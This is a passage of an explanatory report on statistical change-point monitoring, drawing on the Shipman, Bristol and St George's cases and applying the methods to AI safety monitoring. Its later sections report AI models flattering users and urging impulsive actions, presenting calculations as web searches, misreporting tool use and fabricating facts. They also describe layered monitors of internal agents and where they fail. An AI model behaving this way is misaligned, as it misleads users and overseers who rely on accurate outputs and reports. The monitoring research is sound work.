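A Bayesian analyst gives each possible date of the change a prior probability and multiplies it by the probability of the counts if the rate changed then, averaged over the plausible rates. Rescaling these products to add up to 1 gives the probability of each date given the counts. If all dates start out equally likely, then in the ten-week series week 7 has a probability of just over a half, week 9 about a fifth and week 8 about an eighth.

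For the coal mines, *Efficient model exploration with the integrated nested Laplace approximation* (2026) finds 1891 the most probable year for the change, but with a probability of only 0.234, so the change probably happened in another year. It estimates the rate at 3.12 a year before the change (95% interval 2.59 to 3.73) and 0.92 after it (0.71 to 1.17). *Semi-parametric Bayesian change-point model based on the Dirichlet process* (2018) uses different assumptions and finds 1890 the most probable year, with an interval from 1886 to 1896.

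If releases often cause changes, the developer could reasonably give days with a release a higher prior probability. But the estimated date would then partly reflect that assumption, so the developer could not also cite it as independent evidence that the release caused the change.

Both versions assume a single sudden change. *Hidden Markov Model Applications in Change-Point Analysis* (2012) allowed for two changes in the coal data and found a second fall around 1947. A gradual rise, such as the one Sharma and colleagues saw over several months of Claude conversations, has no single date, but the method will usually give one somewhere in the middle of the rise.

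### Dating the change on the day of the alarm

Estimates of when a rate changed can be unstable if they are made as the data arrive. *Lagged Exact Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Parameter Estimation* (2017) reanalyzed the coal record year by year, and the estimated date moved a good deal until the method could use about 25 years of later data.

Saha and Ramdas (2025), in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, construct a set of plausible dates for the change using only the data available at the alarm. In one version, they simulate many streams that change at a candidate date and run the same chart on each. They keep the date if the real data are not unusual compared with the simulated streams. When they simulated a shift of one standard deviation, the chart took about 13 observations to signal and the set contained nine or ten dates on average, so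 the uncertainty about the date was nearly as long as the detection delay.

Their 90% guarantee covers only alarms that follow a real change. They prove that no set of dates before the alarm can have an unconditional guarantee if the chart eventually gives false alarms, because no date is correct when the alarm is false.

### Why the first estimate of the rise is too large

The count in an alarm week tends to overstate the rise, because a chart signals when counts are high, and counts are high partly by luck. With the simple weekly limit of 20, if the true rate has risen by half, from 10 to 15 events a week, the weeks that set off the alarm average 21.7 events, which looks like a rise of 117%. They average 23.4 after a true doubling and 20.8 after no change, so the count in the alarm week is almost useless for telling a doubling from a false alarm. The bias nearly disappears for a threefold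 rise, because almost every week then exceeds the limit.

A CUSUM also tends to overestimate the size of the shift at the alarm. In Wu's simulations of a half-standard-deviation shift, the average estimate was about 0.95 standard deviations, nearly twice the true value. Using only the data between the estimated changepoint and the alarm doesn't fix this, because the same data determine both dates. Saha and Ramdas get a valid interval by calculating one for every plausible change date and combining them. The interval is wide when the alarm comes quickly, because there is little data after the change.

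To remove the bias, the developer estimates the new rate using only the weeks after those that led to the alarm. Four weeks at 20 events a week give 80 events and a standard error of 11%. The developer can get an answer sooner by grading another 200,000 replies from the alarm week, since luck in the first sample doesn't carry over to the second. But a burst of real misuse that week would appear in both samples, so only later weeks can show whether the rise has lasted.

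### What to check first

Hospitals that receive an alarm about deaths also have to decide where to start. *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio* describes Queensland's monitoring programme, which requires investigators to start with the data and move towards the quality of care only as far as the findings justify. Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018) give some evidence for that order in *National hospital mortality surveillance system*. They reviewed 154 CUSUM alerts that England's regulator had pursued with hospitals. Faulty coding of diagnoses was the only problem in 14%, and an unusual mix of patients was the only problem in 2%.

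Finding a data fault is also a poor reason to stop investigating. Coding problems appeared in 77 of the 154 cases, and in 55 of those the hospital also found care it could improve. The hospitals investigated themselves, so these figures are rough. Still, when a developer finds a data fault, the next step is to calculate how much of the rise it explains.

For a chatbot, the sensible order puts first the checks that are quick and that could invalidate the later ones.

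1. **The denominator.** The developer confirms how many outputs the judge graded, and that the sampling rules and exclusions did not change. This takes minutes, and every other comparison depends on it.
2. **The judge.** A changed judge would distort the comparisons of users and topics that follow.
3. **Duplicate users.** Counting the affected accounts and grouping similar requests shows whether a few people or a program produced the rise.
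4. **The traffic mix.** The developer recalculates the expected count for the kinds of request that actually arrived.
5. **Releases and prompt changes near the estimated date.** This comes last because it is the easiest place to find a false explanation.

At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues treat an unexpected rise in a rare violation as suspect, because labelling errors tend to push rare rates upwards. When an alert fires, they rerun the labelling model on the same sampled items, then send the flagged items that most influence the estimate to policy experts. They accept the rise as genuine only after this review. If the model turns out to be biased, they measure its error rates again and correct the figures for the affected days.

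Relabelling the same items keeps the sample fixed, so any difference must come from the labelling. The experts are needed because a judge can make the same mistake twice. Pinterest can concentrate on a few items because its weighted sampling makes some count far more than others, but in a uniform sample every flag counts equally, so people should read them all. The developer should also have the current judge relabel some weeks from before the rise, since a higher rate than first recorded for those weeks would mean that the judge has changed.

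The coal mine disasters show the risk in the last check. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007) marks the Coal Mines Regulation Act of 1887 on its chart of the disasters, and *Lagged Exact Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* links the fall in disasters to that Act, although it estimates that the change came in 1891, the record's 41st year. *Fast and scalable non-parametric Bayesian inference for Poisson point processes* (2018) lists other possible causes, including falling labour productivity from the end of the 1880s and the founding of the Miners' Federation in 1889. It also notes that a more precise analysis would adjust for the size of the industry, which is the denominator problem again.

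A developer who changes something twice a week will find about six changes in any three-week interval, so the interval is better for ruling out causes than for identifying one. A release after the interval ends probably didn't start the rise. To confirm that a suspected change caused the rise, the developer can compare versions with and without it, by replaying old conversations or by splitting users between them at random.

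If the harm is severe, the developer shouldn't wait for all five checks before limiting it. In the hospital system, a typical alert letter went out 15 weeks after the chart crossed its limit, and investigations that reviewed patients' notes typically took a year.

### What an alarm does to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The chatbot's safety case might include the claim that fewer than 15 in 100,000 replies give unsafe advice about self-harm. The baseline is 5 in 100,000, so a doubling to 10 would set off the CUSUM even though the claim would still be true.

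*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, links monitoring to such claims. Each indicator compares a measurement with a threshold, and crossing the threshold means the linked claim is false. The standard also requires leading indicators, which warn of trouble before serious losses. For the chatbot's claim, a rise that stays under 15 is a leading indicator.

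When the measurement is noisy, one high count is not enough to refute a claim. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) uses evidence from operation to raise or lower confidence in a claim. A developer can do something similar for a rate by setting two limits. If the true rate were exactly at a bound of 15 per 100,000, a fresh sample of 200,000 replies would contain 30 harmful ones on average. A count of 40 or more is good evidence that the rate is above the bound, and a count of 20 or fewer is good evidence that it is below. Each result would have less than a 5% chance if the rate were at the bound. A developer who repeats the test every week needs stricter limits.

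| Fresh sample of 200,000 | Effect on the safety case | Response agreed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 40 or more harmful replies | The claim is probably false | Roll back the change or restrict the product until the rate falls |
| 21 to 39 | The claim lacks support for now | Grade more by a set deadline, and restrict the product if the result is still unclear |
| 20 or fewer, after an alarm | The claim stands, but with less margin if the rise is real | Find the cause and revise the expected rate |

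The last row still matters because many safety cases assume that a model will keep behaving as it did in testing, and a confirmed rise contradicts that assumption even when the rate is within the bound. If the rate has doubled from 5 to 10, a second doubling would take it past the bound.

*Detection and Management of Outliers for National Clinical Audits* (2017), from the Healthcare Quality Improvement Partnership (HQIP), describes a comparable system for English hospitals, though it is for batches of data, not continuous monitoring. A result more than two standard deviations from the target is an "alert", and one more than three away is an "alarm". The auditors have ten working days to check their data, and the hospital then has 25 to reply. The regulator accepts that alerts may be due to chance, but it expects an action plan after an alarm. The guidance also mentions a proposal for separate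 thresholds for evidence of safety and evidence of danger.

The statisticians who advised HQIP explain that the right threshold depends on what will happen to a hospital that crosses it, so the threshold and the response have to be chosen together. Choosing the response beforehand also prevents a developer with a product to protect from raising the threshold, or accepting the first convenient explanation, after a bad result.

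AI developers have been vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's commitment that its safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", and notes that the developer could explain what would make an update necessary. *Defeater Cards* (2026) offers a form for recording anything that could undermine a safety case, with spaces for the affected claim, the triggering event, the response and the remaining risk. Before release, a developer could fill in one card for a rate above the bound and another for a rise that stays below it.

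## Would these charts have caught Harold Shipman and the Bristol heart surgery deaths?

Harold Shipman was a family doctor near Manchester who murdered his patients, most of them older women, for more than twenty years until police arrested him in 1998. A public inquiry confirmed 215 victims and judged another 45 probable. During the same period, more children died after surgery for heart defects at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, in the west of England, than at comparable hospitals. A second public inquiry examined Bristol's results from 1984 to 1995. Statisticians helped both inquiries, and their analyses are a rare test of these charts on real harm.

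### Shipman's death certificates

Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, applied a risk-adjusted version of Wald's test to Shipman's patients aged 65 and over from 1979 to 1997. Depending on the data source and comparison group, the test could have signalled in 1985, thirteen years before Shipman's arrest, or in 1997, only one year before it.

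Death certificates support the earlier date. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) describes a review by Richard Baker, who counted the certificates Shipman signed for people who died at home or in his practice and compared the count with the number expected from the behaviour of other local doctors. By 1998, the excess among patients over 64 was 175 women and 49 men. A year after Baker's report, the inquiry confirmed almost exactly that number of victims in the same age group.

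By 1984, Shipman had signed 105 of these certificates for older patients, when 59.2 were expected. In a test for a doubling of the rate, the running sum is 105 × 0.693 − 59.2, or 13.6. A Bonferroni correction for Britain's 25,000 or so family doctors allows each innocent doctor only a 1 in 500,000 chance of a false alarm. That puts Wald's upper limit at about 13.1, so Shipman's sum had already crossed it.

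A less careful test would have singled out Shipman sooner, along with many innocent doctors. In 1979 he signed 40 death certificates against an expected 25.3. Chance would produce an excess that large about 0.4% of the time, which is 100 doctors out of 25,000. The running sum at that point was only 2.4.

According to Spiegelhalter and Best, the chart could have detected Shipman at the end of 1985. He killed his 65th confirmed victim, a woman they call Laura Macey, in January 1986, so 151 of his 215 confirmed victims died after the chart could have detected him.

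This result depends heavily on the comparison rate. If the other local doctors had signed a fifth more certificates, the expected number by 1984 would have been 71 and Shipman's sum would have been 1.7 instead of 13.6. The choice of deaths matters as much. If the chart had covered every death among his patients, including those in hospital, and the expected number had been 150, the same 46 extra deaths would have given a sum of −14, low enough to conclude that his rate had not doubled. Making the limit twice as strict, at 1 in a million, raises it only from 13.1 to 13.8.

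### The same chart on a thousand doctors

A test on Shipman alone can't show how many innocent doctors would also have triggered an alarm, so the inquiry commissioned a team at Imperial College London to find out. In *Following Shipman*, Aylin, Best and colleagues (2003) ran CUSUM charts on the yearly deaths of patients registered with 1,009 family doctors in five English health authorities from 1993 to 1999. They widened the limits to allow for unrecorded differences between patients.

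Aylin and colleagues used a chart designed to detect a rise of two standard deviations, and 33 doctors, including Shipman, crossed its limit. They had calculated that this limit would detect 97% of such rises with a false-alarm rate of 5%. According to Spiegelhalter and Best, the 5% is a false discovery rate, the share of alarms expected to be false, so only about two of the 33 should have been false. But Aylin and colleagues thought that poor data and the number of patients in nursing homes or hospices probably explained most of the alarms other than Shipman's. Their 5% allowed for chance and typical variation between doctors, but not for a doctor who looked after several nursing homes.

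With a chart designed to detect a rise of four standard deviations, 12 doctors crossed the limit, again including Shipman. According to an estimate in evidence submitted to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a later public inquiry into baby deaths at an English hospital, this signal would have come about 18 months before anyone raised concerns about him. That is more than a decade after the date the death certificates suggest, partly because the linked records the team needed began only in 1993.

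The stricter chart was also badly suited to detecting Shipman's earlier killings. Thomas's *Could maths have caught Shipman?* reports that in the early 1990s these records showed about ten more deaths a year than expected among his patients, an excess of 1.7 standard deviations. A CUSUM designed to detect a rise of four standard deviations has a reference value of two, so it doesn't tend to climb when the excess is 1.7. By 1998, the excess was nearly 40 deaths, or 6.6 standard deviations. The chart probably caught Shipman only because he had begun killing more often.

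#### The other eleven

Five of the other 11 doctors worked in West Sussex, a county with many nursing homes. *An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates* (Billett, Kendall and Old, 2005) studied each of them in the year the doctor's chart crossed the limit. Even after adjustment for patients' age and sex, each had between 16 and 29 more deaths than expected that year. Shipman's excess was lower, at about ten a year in the early 1990s, so the size of the excess could not have distinguished him from them.

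Two experienced family doctors then read the notes of 153 patients whose death certificates the five had signed. In 114 cases, at least one reviewer would also have issued the certificate. In the other 39, the notes contained too little information for either to decide. The reviewers found no evidence of poor care.

More than a third of deaths among the five doctors' patients happened in nursing homes, compared with 10.5% of deaths nationally. The doctors with the largest shares of nursing home deaths also had the highest death rates (a correlation of 0.95, though with only five doctors). Billett and colleagues concluded that nursing homes were the most likely explanation for the high death rates. The reviewers knew which doctors were under investigation and had no notes from other doctors' patients for comparison. Billett and colleagues also pointed out that nursing home care can be poor,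 so a link with nursing homes doesn't prove that every death was unavoidable.

At the rates in this study, charts for the roughly 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales would have flagged about 300 to 860 innocent doctors over seven years. Billett and colleagues found that investigating five such doctors was slow and expensive.

### Six records of the Bristol operations

At Bristol, the difficulty was that the records were imperfect and nobody had put them together. *An initial synthesis of statistical sources* (Spiegelhalter, 1999) compared six of them for the inquiry. Two came from administrative systems, the hospital's own and a national one called Hospital Episode Statistics. The other four came from clinicians: coded clinical records, the surgeons' logs, a regional heart register and the UK Cardiac Surgical Register, to which surgeons across the country reported voluntarily.

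The six sources gave fairly similar counts of operations and child deaths at Bristol. Estimating excess deaths also requires data from other hospitals, which only two of the sources had. The table gives those two sources' results for open-heart operations.

| | Hospital Episode Statistics, 1991 to March 1995 | Cardiac Surgical Register, 1988 to March 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate at Bristol | 14% | 14% |
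| Death rate at 11 other centres, adjusted for age | 7% | 9% |
| Deaths at Bristol | 62 | 139 |
| Estimated excess deaths | 34.3 | 47.3 |

Both sources show an excess of deaths, but it is about half of all deaths in one and a third in the other. Part of the difference arises because the register covers a longer period. The sources differ more on single procedures. For one group of operations on children with transposed main arteries, the death rate is 58% in the hospital statistics and 19% in the register. For a defect in the wall between the heart's chambers (an atrioventricular septal defect), the rates are 35% and 31%.

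If every child is given the same expected risk, a test for doubled odds of death ends with a sum of about 16 on the hospital statistics and about 9 on the register. Wald's upper limit for a 1-in-1,000 chance of error is 6.9, so both sources would have triggered an alarm before April 1995 despite their disagreement. For a chart of a single procedure, the result might depend on the source.

Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues tested the charts retrospectively on Bristol patients under one year old and estimated that the alarm could have come after the 1991 Cardiac Surgical Register was published. The register's data show excess deaths going back to 1988, so the alarm would have come too late for children who had already died.

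Comparing Bristol with other hospitals was essential because death rates after open-heart surgery fell elsewhere but apparently not at Bristol. A chart that compared Bristol only with its own past would have had little to detect, since there was no sudden rise. A chatbot developer who compares a model only with its own past could similarly miss a harm that other developers have learned to reduce.

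Spiegelhalter was cautious about the figures because he could adjust for age, type of operation and period, but not for how ill each child was. He still thought the usual differences between patients were unlikely to explain so large a gap. He also found that one other centre appeared to have a similar excess of deaths in open operations on children over one year old, so charts on every centre would probably have raised more than one alarm.

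### The transplant programme at St George's

In 2000, St George's Hospital in London suspended its heart transplants because more patients seemed to be dying than before. Newspapers reported that 80% of the last ten patients had died, more than five times the national average. Poloniecki, Sismanidis and colleagues (2004), in *Retrospective cohort study of false alarm rates*, later applied seven rules to the full record of 371 transplants since 1986. Of these patients, 79 (21%) died within 30 days of surgery. The researchers had no reliable national average, so they used a benchmark of 15%.

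| Rule | First alarm (operation and year) | Alarm at the end? | Chance of a false alarm during the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average death rate significantly different from 15% | 16th, 1988 | Yes | 17% |
| Average death rate significantly above 20% | 19th, 1988 | No | 28% |
| Eight or more deaths in ten consecutive cases | 230th, 1994 | No | 0.2% |
| Five deaths in a row | 230th, 1994 | No | 2.3% |
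| SPRT, 20% against 15% | 56th, 1990 | Yes | 5% |
| CUSUM chart | 57th, 1990 | Yes | 11% |
| CRAM chart | 104th, 1991 (a fall in deaths) | No | 25% |

The last rule, the cumulative risk adjusted mortality (CRAM) chart, compares recent operations with earlier ones at the same hospital. Its only signal was for an improvement.

None of the seven rules gave its first signal in 2000. The rules that compared the whole record with a benchmark signalled mainly because of the programme's early years, when 12 of the first 30 patients died. Five of the last ten patients died within 30 days, although newspapers reported eight deaths. Poloniecki and colleagues suspect that the newspapers used a different survival period or ordered the cases differently. In the programme's last three years, nine of 55 patients (16%) died, which is close to the benchmark.

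If the true death rate is 15%, a given group of ten operations has a 1% chance of five or more deaths. But 371 operations contain 37 separate groups of ten, and the chance that at least one of them has five or more deaths is about 31%. That chance is higher still if groups can overlap.

The evidence is stronger after adjusting for patients' risk. The hospital had data on risk factors for 132 transplants from April 1995 onwards, and 24 of those patients died. Published risk weights predict about 12 deaths, and if the average were 12, there would be 24 or more only about 0.1% of the time. However, the 132 include the cases that prompted the inquiry. Without the last ten transplants, there were 19 deaths against about 11 expected, and the chance of 19 or more is about 1.6%. That is moderate evidence of a high death rate over several years, if the published weights suited these patients, but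 it doesn't show that the programme suddenly became worse in 2000.

The CUSUM would also have been too slow to help. By the standard approximations, it would take an average of nearly 300 operations to detect a rise in the death rate from 15% to 20%, which would have taken St George's more than ten years. The paper gives an average of 29 operations, but that can't be right, because 29 operations at a 20% death rate would include about six deaths, and the chart's limit is an excess of 9.4.

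Poloniecki had already developed the CRAM chart at the hospital in 1995. *Cumulative risk adjusted mortality chart for detecting changes in death rate* (Poloniecki, Valencia and Littlejohns, 1998) applied it to all 3,983 heart operations from January 1992 to August 1995. The chart crossed its limits at operations 1,651 and 2,189, and returned within the usual 5% limits 86 and 34 operations later, respectively. A separate comparison by year found no significant change in the adjusted death rate, so both alarms may have been due to chance.

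The worst run of transplant deaths, eight deaths in ten cases, came late in 1994. If the hospital operated at a steady pace, both alarms came before that run, and the combined chart did not signal during it. Transplants were only about 4% of the operations, so other patients' results outweighed theirs on the combined chart.

### Choosing the test after seeing the deaths

An analyst who tests a chart on a known disaster already knows where to look. For Shipman, that knowledge could influence the choice of age group, place of death, comparison doctors and size of rise to detect, and different choices changed the date of the alarm by twelve years. Poloniecki and colleagues make the general point that nobody can calculate a test's false-alarm rate if someone decided to run it, or chose it over other tests, after seeing poor results.

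If an analyst tries all seven of their rules on a programme whose true death rate is 15% and reports any that signals, the chance of a false alarm is at least 28%, the figure for the most lenient rule alone. It would be about 63% if the rules were independent, but they use the same data, so the true chance is probably between the two.

Hindsight is a weaker objection in Shipman's case, because the study of 1,009 doctors did not single him out and the team set its limits from calculated rates of detection and false alarm. His chart crossed the limit under both designs. The study is still partly a product of hindsight, since nobody would have commissioned it without him, but the other doctors' results give a realistic count of the alarms investigators would have faced. Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues also made a smaller check of this kind, testing a team of adult heart surgeons in London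 and finding no significant deviation from expected performance.

The defenders also don't claim that an alarm alone would have caught Shipman. Spiegelhalter and Best regard the charts as a screening tool that directs further investigation. They expect many signals to come from faulty data or unusual patients, and they want each investigation to proceed in cautious stages. According to the evidence to the Thirlwall Inquiry, the signal would not by itself have shown that Shipman was a murderer. Nursing homes explained the deaths among the other doctors' patients, but an investigator who looked into them would have found that they did not explain the deaths among Shipman's.

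This defence assumes that the investigation would have been good. In 1985, a reviewer would have relied on Shipman's own notes about each death. Even for the innocent doctors in West Sussex, a quarter of the notes were too thin to judge.

#### Data that nobody had collected

Spiegelhalter and Best say that Shipman was only "theoretically" detectable, because data on the death rates of individual family doctors had never been available. Baker assembled his figures after the arrest. The Imperial team had to link several national datasets to find how many patients each doctor had and how many died. According to the Health Foundation, a British health charity, the inquiry's fifth report found no monitoring systems in the local health bodies of the time that might have detected irregular conduct.

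The final report of the Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry lists the six data sources as available at the time, but the national hospital statistics were too poor to use before 1991, and the other national source was voluntary. Spiegelhalter's synthesis leaves open what anyone could reasonably have known when the operations took place. Charting the deaths would have required someone with access to the other centres' results, the authority to ask questions and a reason to do the calculation.

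A chatbot developer has its own logs, so it can test a chart on past data much more fairly than these analysts could. Suppose it replays a known incident and can choose among 20 harm categories, three ways of counting (replies, conversations or users) and three baseline periods, which makes 180 possible charts. If each has a 5% chance of signalling by luck in the weeks before the incident, about nine will appear to have predicted it. To avoid this, the developer should fix the settings using older data, run the chart on every stream, and report any other alarms alongside the one for the incident.

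### What later monitoring found

In December 2004, the Shipman Inquiry recommended a national system for monitoring the death rates of family doctors' patients. Paul Aylin had suggested in Digital Health's 2003 article *Data Improvements Essential to Make GP Monitoring Work* that, in such a system, a national service could link the records and run the analysis, while local health bodies helped to interpret the charts.

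Since 2004, patients in the UK have registered with a practice instead of an individual doctor. This makes such a system less useful for catching a murderer, because one doctor's excess deaths are mixed with colleagues' results. Shipman's excess of ten deaths a year was 1.7 standard deviations for one doctor's patients. In a practice of seven similar doctors, the size of the one he worked in until the early 1990s, the same excess would be about 0.6. A pilot in Northern Ireland that monitored practices raised alarms about 15.8% of them, and investigators attributed every alarm to differences between patients.

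Monitoring has done better in hospitals. The CUSUM alerts sent to English hospitals grew out of work for the Bristol inquiry, according to *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*. The charts were already in routine use when they helped to prompt the Mid Staffordshire investigation, so that success depended less on hindsight than the tests on Shipman and Bristol did.

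Children's heart surgeons have also begun to monitor their own results. *Real time monitoring of risk-adjusted paediatric cardiac surgery outcomes* (Pagel, Utley and colleagues, 2018) describes how three British centres helped to develop software that draws a VLAD of deaths within 30 days of surgery. The centres run the software themselves, so surgical teams no longer have to wait for an outside analyst to tell them when their results diverge from what was expected.

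## How have rises in AI misbehaviour been noticed in practice?

The best-documented cases come from OpenAI and Anthropic between April 2025 and September 2026. In most of them, the developer missed the problem before release, or was slow to notice it, because nobody was measuring what had changed. Better statistics would have helped in only some cases.

### An update that users liked

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

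OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a timeline. The company finished releasing the new version of its model on Friday 25 April, and staff spent the weekend watching early usage, internal signals and user feedback. By Sunday they had concluded that the model was misbehaving. They first responded that night, about three days after the release began, by changing the model's standing instructions. On Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

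The tests before release had mostly looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. It was researching related problems, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy.

Charting the data OpenAI already had would not have revealed the problem sooner, and a chart of user approval would probably have shown an improvement. The update had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies, so those ratings were a poor check on whether the model had become too agreeable. The method Sheahan later described looks for users whose mood gets worse, so it would also tend to miss flattery that people enjoy.

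OpenAI could easily have detected the change before the release by using a judge for sycophancy. If the judge had labelled 1% of the old version's replies and 2% of the new version's as sycophantic, about 1,800 graded replies from each version would have been enough to detect the doubling with 80% power, by the square-root formula for an estimated baseline. Even a small A/B test could have supplied that many.

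### Faults that looked like ordinary variation

In August 2025, some users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude was giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the early reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. The company began investigating in late August, when complaints became more frequent and persistent, and found three separate faults in the systems that run the model. These faults affected quality rather than safety, but detecting them involved the same problem of telling a real rise from noise.

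According to the status notice quoted in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025), one fault affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, with a greater impact from 29 August. Another lasted from 26 August to 5 September. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the routing fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*.

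A running chart of complaints might have prompted an earlier investigation, because it adds up small excesses that look like noise from day to day. But complaints come in bursts, especially once people start discussing a problem online, so the chart would need wide limits to avoid false alarms.

A fault that affects few requests is also hard to see in an overall average. Suppose it reaches 1% of requests and makes a bad answer ten times as likely there. The overall rate of bad answers rises by only 9%, and detecting that takes about 800 baseline events, or 80 weeks of grading at the running example's 10 events a week. Charting the affected servers separately would shorten this to about three weeks. If the fault reached 16% of requests, the overall rate would rise to 2.4 times its baseline, and the overall chart would need only about half a week.

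Claude runs on three hardware platforms (InfoQ, *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, 2025), so hardware is a natural way to divide the data. Bad answers are far more common than harmful ones, so a chart of answer quality would detect a rise sooner than you would expect from these figures. A simple program could have counted answers with unexpected characters without a judge.

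### A behaviour with no name

Calculator hacking, in which a model presents sums as web searches, first appeared in GPT-5.1 in late 2025. OpenAI describes it as the most frequent misaligned behaviour in the releases it studied, so it must have been more common than GPT-5.4's fabricated facts, which occurred at a rate of 322 per 100,000 replies. At 200,000 graded replies a week, calculator hacking would have produced more than 90 cases a day, and a chart would have signalled the rise within hours.

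But nobody could chart calculator hacking until somebody had defined it, and Williams and colleagues do not say how long after the release that happened. They claim that an audit of replayed conversations would have found it before the release. This is also a hindsight test, like the charts of Shipman's patients, but it is more convincing than most because the audit searches for new kinds of misbehaviour in general.

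#### A forecast that pointed the wrong way

Once OpenAI had defined the behaviour, it could forecast and measure its rate. It forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, far below the 11.0 that GPT-5.2 had produced in real use. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would have the same rate as GPT-5.2 would have given an estimate about three times too low.

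The table shows the rates, in cases per 100,000 replies, of four behaviours that became more common in GPT-5.4. The last column gives the average time an output-by-output CUSUM would take to signal if the developer graded 200,000 replies a week, used GPT-5.2's rate as the baseline, designed the chart to detect a doubling and accepted one false alarm a year.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use | Time for a chart to signal |
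|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 1.5 days |
| Encouraging harmful reliance on the chatbot | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 2 days |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 5 days |
| Misreporting tool use | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 8 hours |

Two of the four forecasts predicted a fall when the rate in fact roughly tripled, so a developer with a good forecast still needs a chart after release. Ordinary drift would cause more false alarms than the calculation allows for, but the developer could use a stricter limit, because making false alarms about seven times rarer would add only half a day to the time needed to detect the rise in calculator hacking.

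Williams and colleagues did not try to detect these rises quickly. To keep their test fair, they waited until 21 April 2026, nearly six weeks after the first conversations in the sample, to look at the GPT-5.4 results. Their study therefore can't show how soon OpenAI noticed the changes through its other monitoring.

### Failures during internal use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a case where staff noticed new kinds of failure before any public release. Staff had limited access to a model trained to work on long tasks, and while using it they saw failures that the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, then built new tests from those failures, improved the model's training and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

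A chart would have added little here, because one serious failure of a new kind is reason enough to stop and investigate. Charts become useful afterwards, when the developer wants to know whether the repair worked and has to choose what to count. OpenAI points out that a persistent model has more opportunities to take unwanted actions, so, as with longer conversations, the rate per task can rise while the rate per action stays the same.

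### What OpenAI has published about its monitoring

In OpenAI's deployment study, Williams and colleagues graphed each behaviour's weekly rate with error bars, which is the closest the study comes to a control chart. They used the graphs to measure drift and did not draw alarm limits. The graphs exclude weeks with samples smaller than half the median size, and they omit GPT-5.4 because its data covered too little of its time in use.

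Neither that study nor the account of the sycophancy update gives an alarm limit or a false-alarm rate for any harm. Without those figures, outsiders can't interpret a developer's statement that its monitoring found nothing unusual. In the running example, a weekly limit of 20 will usually catch a doubling within two weeks, but will take about eight months to catch a 25% rise.

#### Layers of review

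OpenAI described its system for watching its own staff's use of AI agents in October 2026, in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The purpose is to let people intervene before an incident gets worse. The system has four automated layers:

- Activation probes, which look for signs of trouble in a model's internal activations.
- A model that acts as a reviewer.
- An agent that investigates.
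- A further automated investigation.

After these comes a human response. This design is suited to finding individual incidents, which is a different task from measuring a rate.

Reviewing outputs in several layers can remove most false alarms. Suppose each of three layers passes on 90% of the harmful cases it receives and 1% of the harmless ones. If the layers make mistakes independently, then out of 100,000 outputs with 5 harmful ones, about 3.6 harmful cases and 0.1 harmless ones reach a person, so nearly every case that person sees is real. A single judge with a 1% false positive rate would send about 1,000 false alarms. In practice, the layers probably share some mistakes, because language models tend to find the same cases confusing.

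The number of confirmed incidents depends on the settings of every layer. If an update raises the first layer's recall from 90% to 99%, confirmed incidents rise by 10% even though the agents' behaviour hasn't changed. A developer who wants to track the rate has to keep the layers fixed or regularly have people grade an unfiltered random sample.

OpenAI lists several ways to test its monitors, including recorded incidents, simulated attacks, red-teaming and audits of current internal traffic. Recorded incidents include only failures that somebody found, but audits can reveal others if the auditors don't rely on the monitors to choose what they read.

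OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) describes the company's wider approach, which combines fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and internal use, deployment simulation, and audits that try to provoke misbehaviour. Simulation is the method designed to estimate how often ordinary users will encounter a problem.

### What outsiders can measure

People outside a company usually can't see its logs. Sheahan and Carroll tested whether WildChat, a public collection of chats, could be used instead. They graded new replies from five OpenAI models to about 100,000 WildChat conversations for 19 categories of misbehaviour, and compared the rates with those in real use.

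The WildChat estimates were typically within about a factor of three of the real rates, and 95% were within a factor of 11. That is accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, because the real rates ranged over four orders of magnitude, but much too imprecise to show that a rate has doubled.

Comparing two models on the same conversations should work better, because some errors affect both equally. But Williams and colleagues found that comparisons using WildChat correctly identified which of two OpenAI models had the lower rate only 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Small counts are part of the reason. At 5 harmful replies per 100,000, each model produces only about five events, whereas detecting a doubling would take about 18 baseline events, or 360,000 conversations per model, more than a third of the whole collection.

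#### Agents and hidden reasoning

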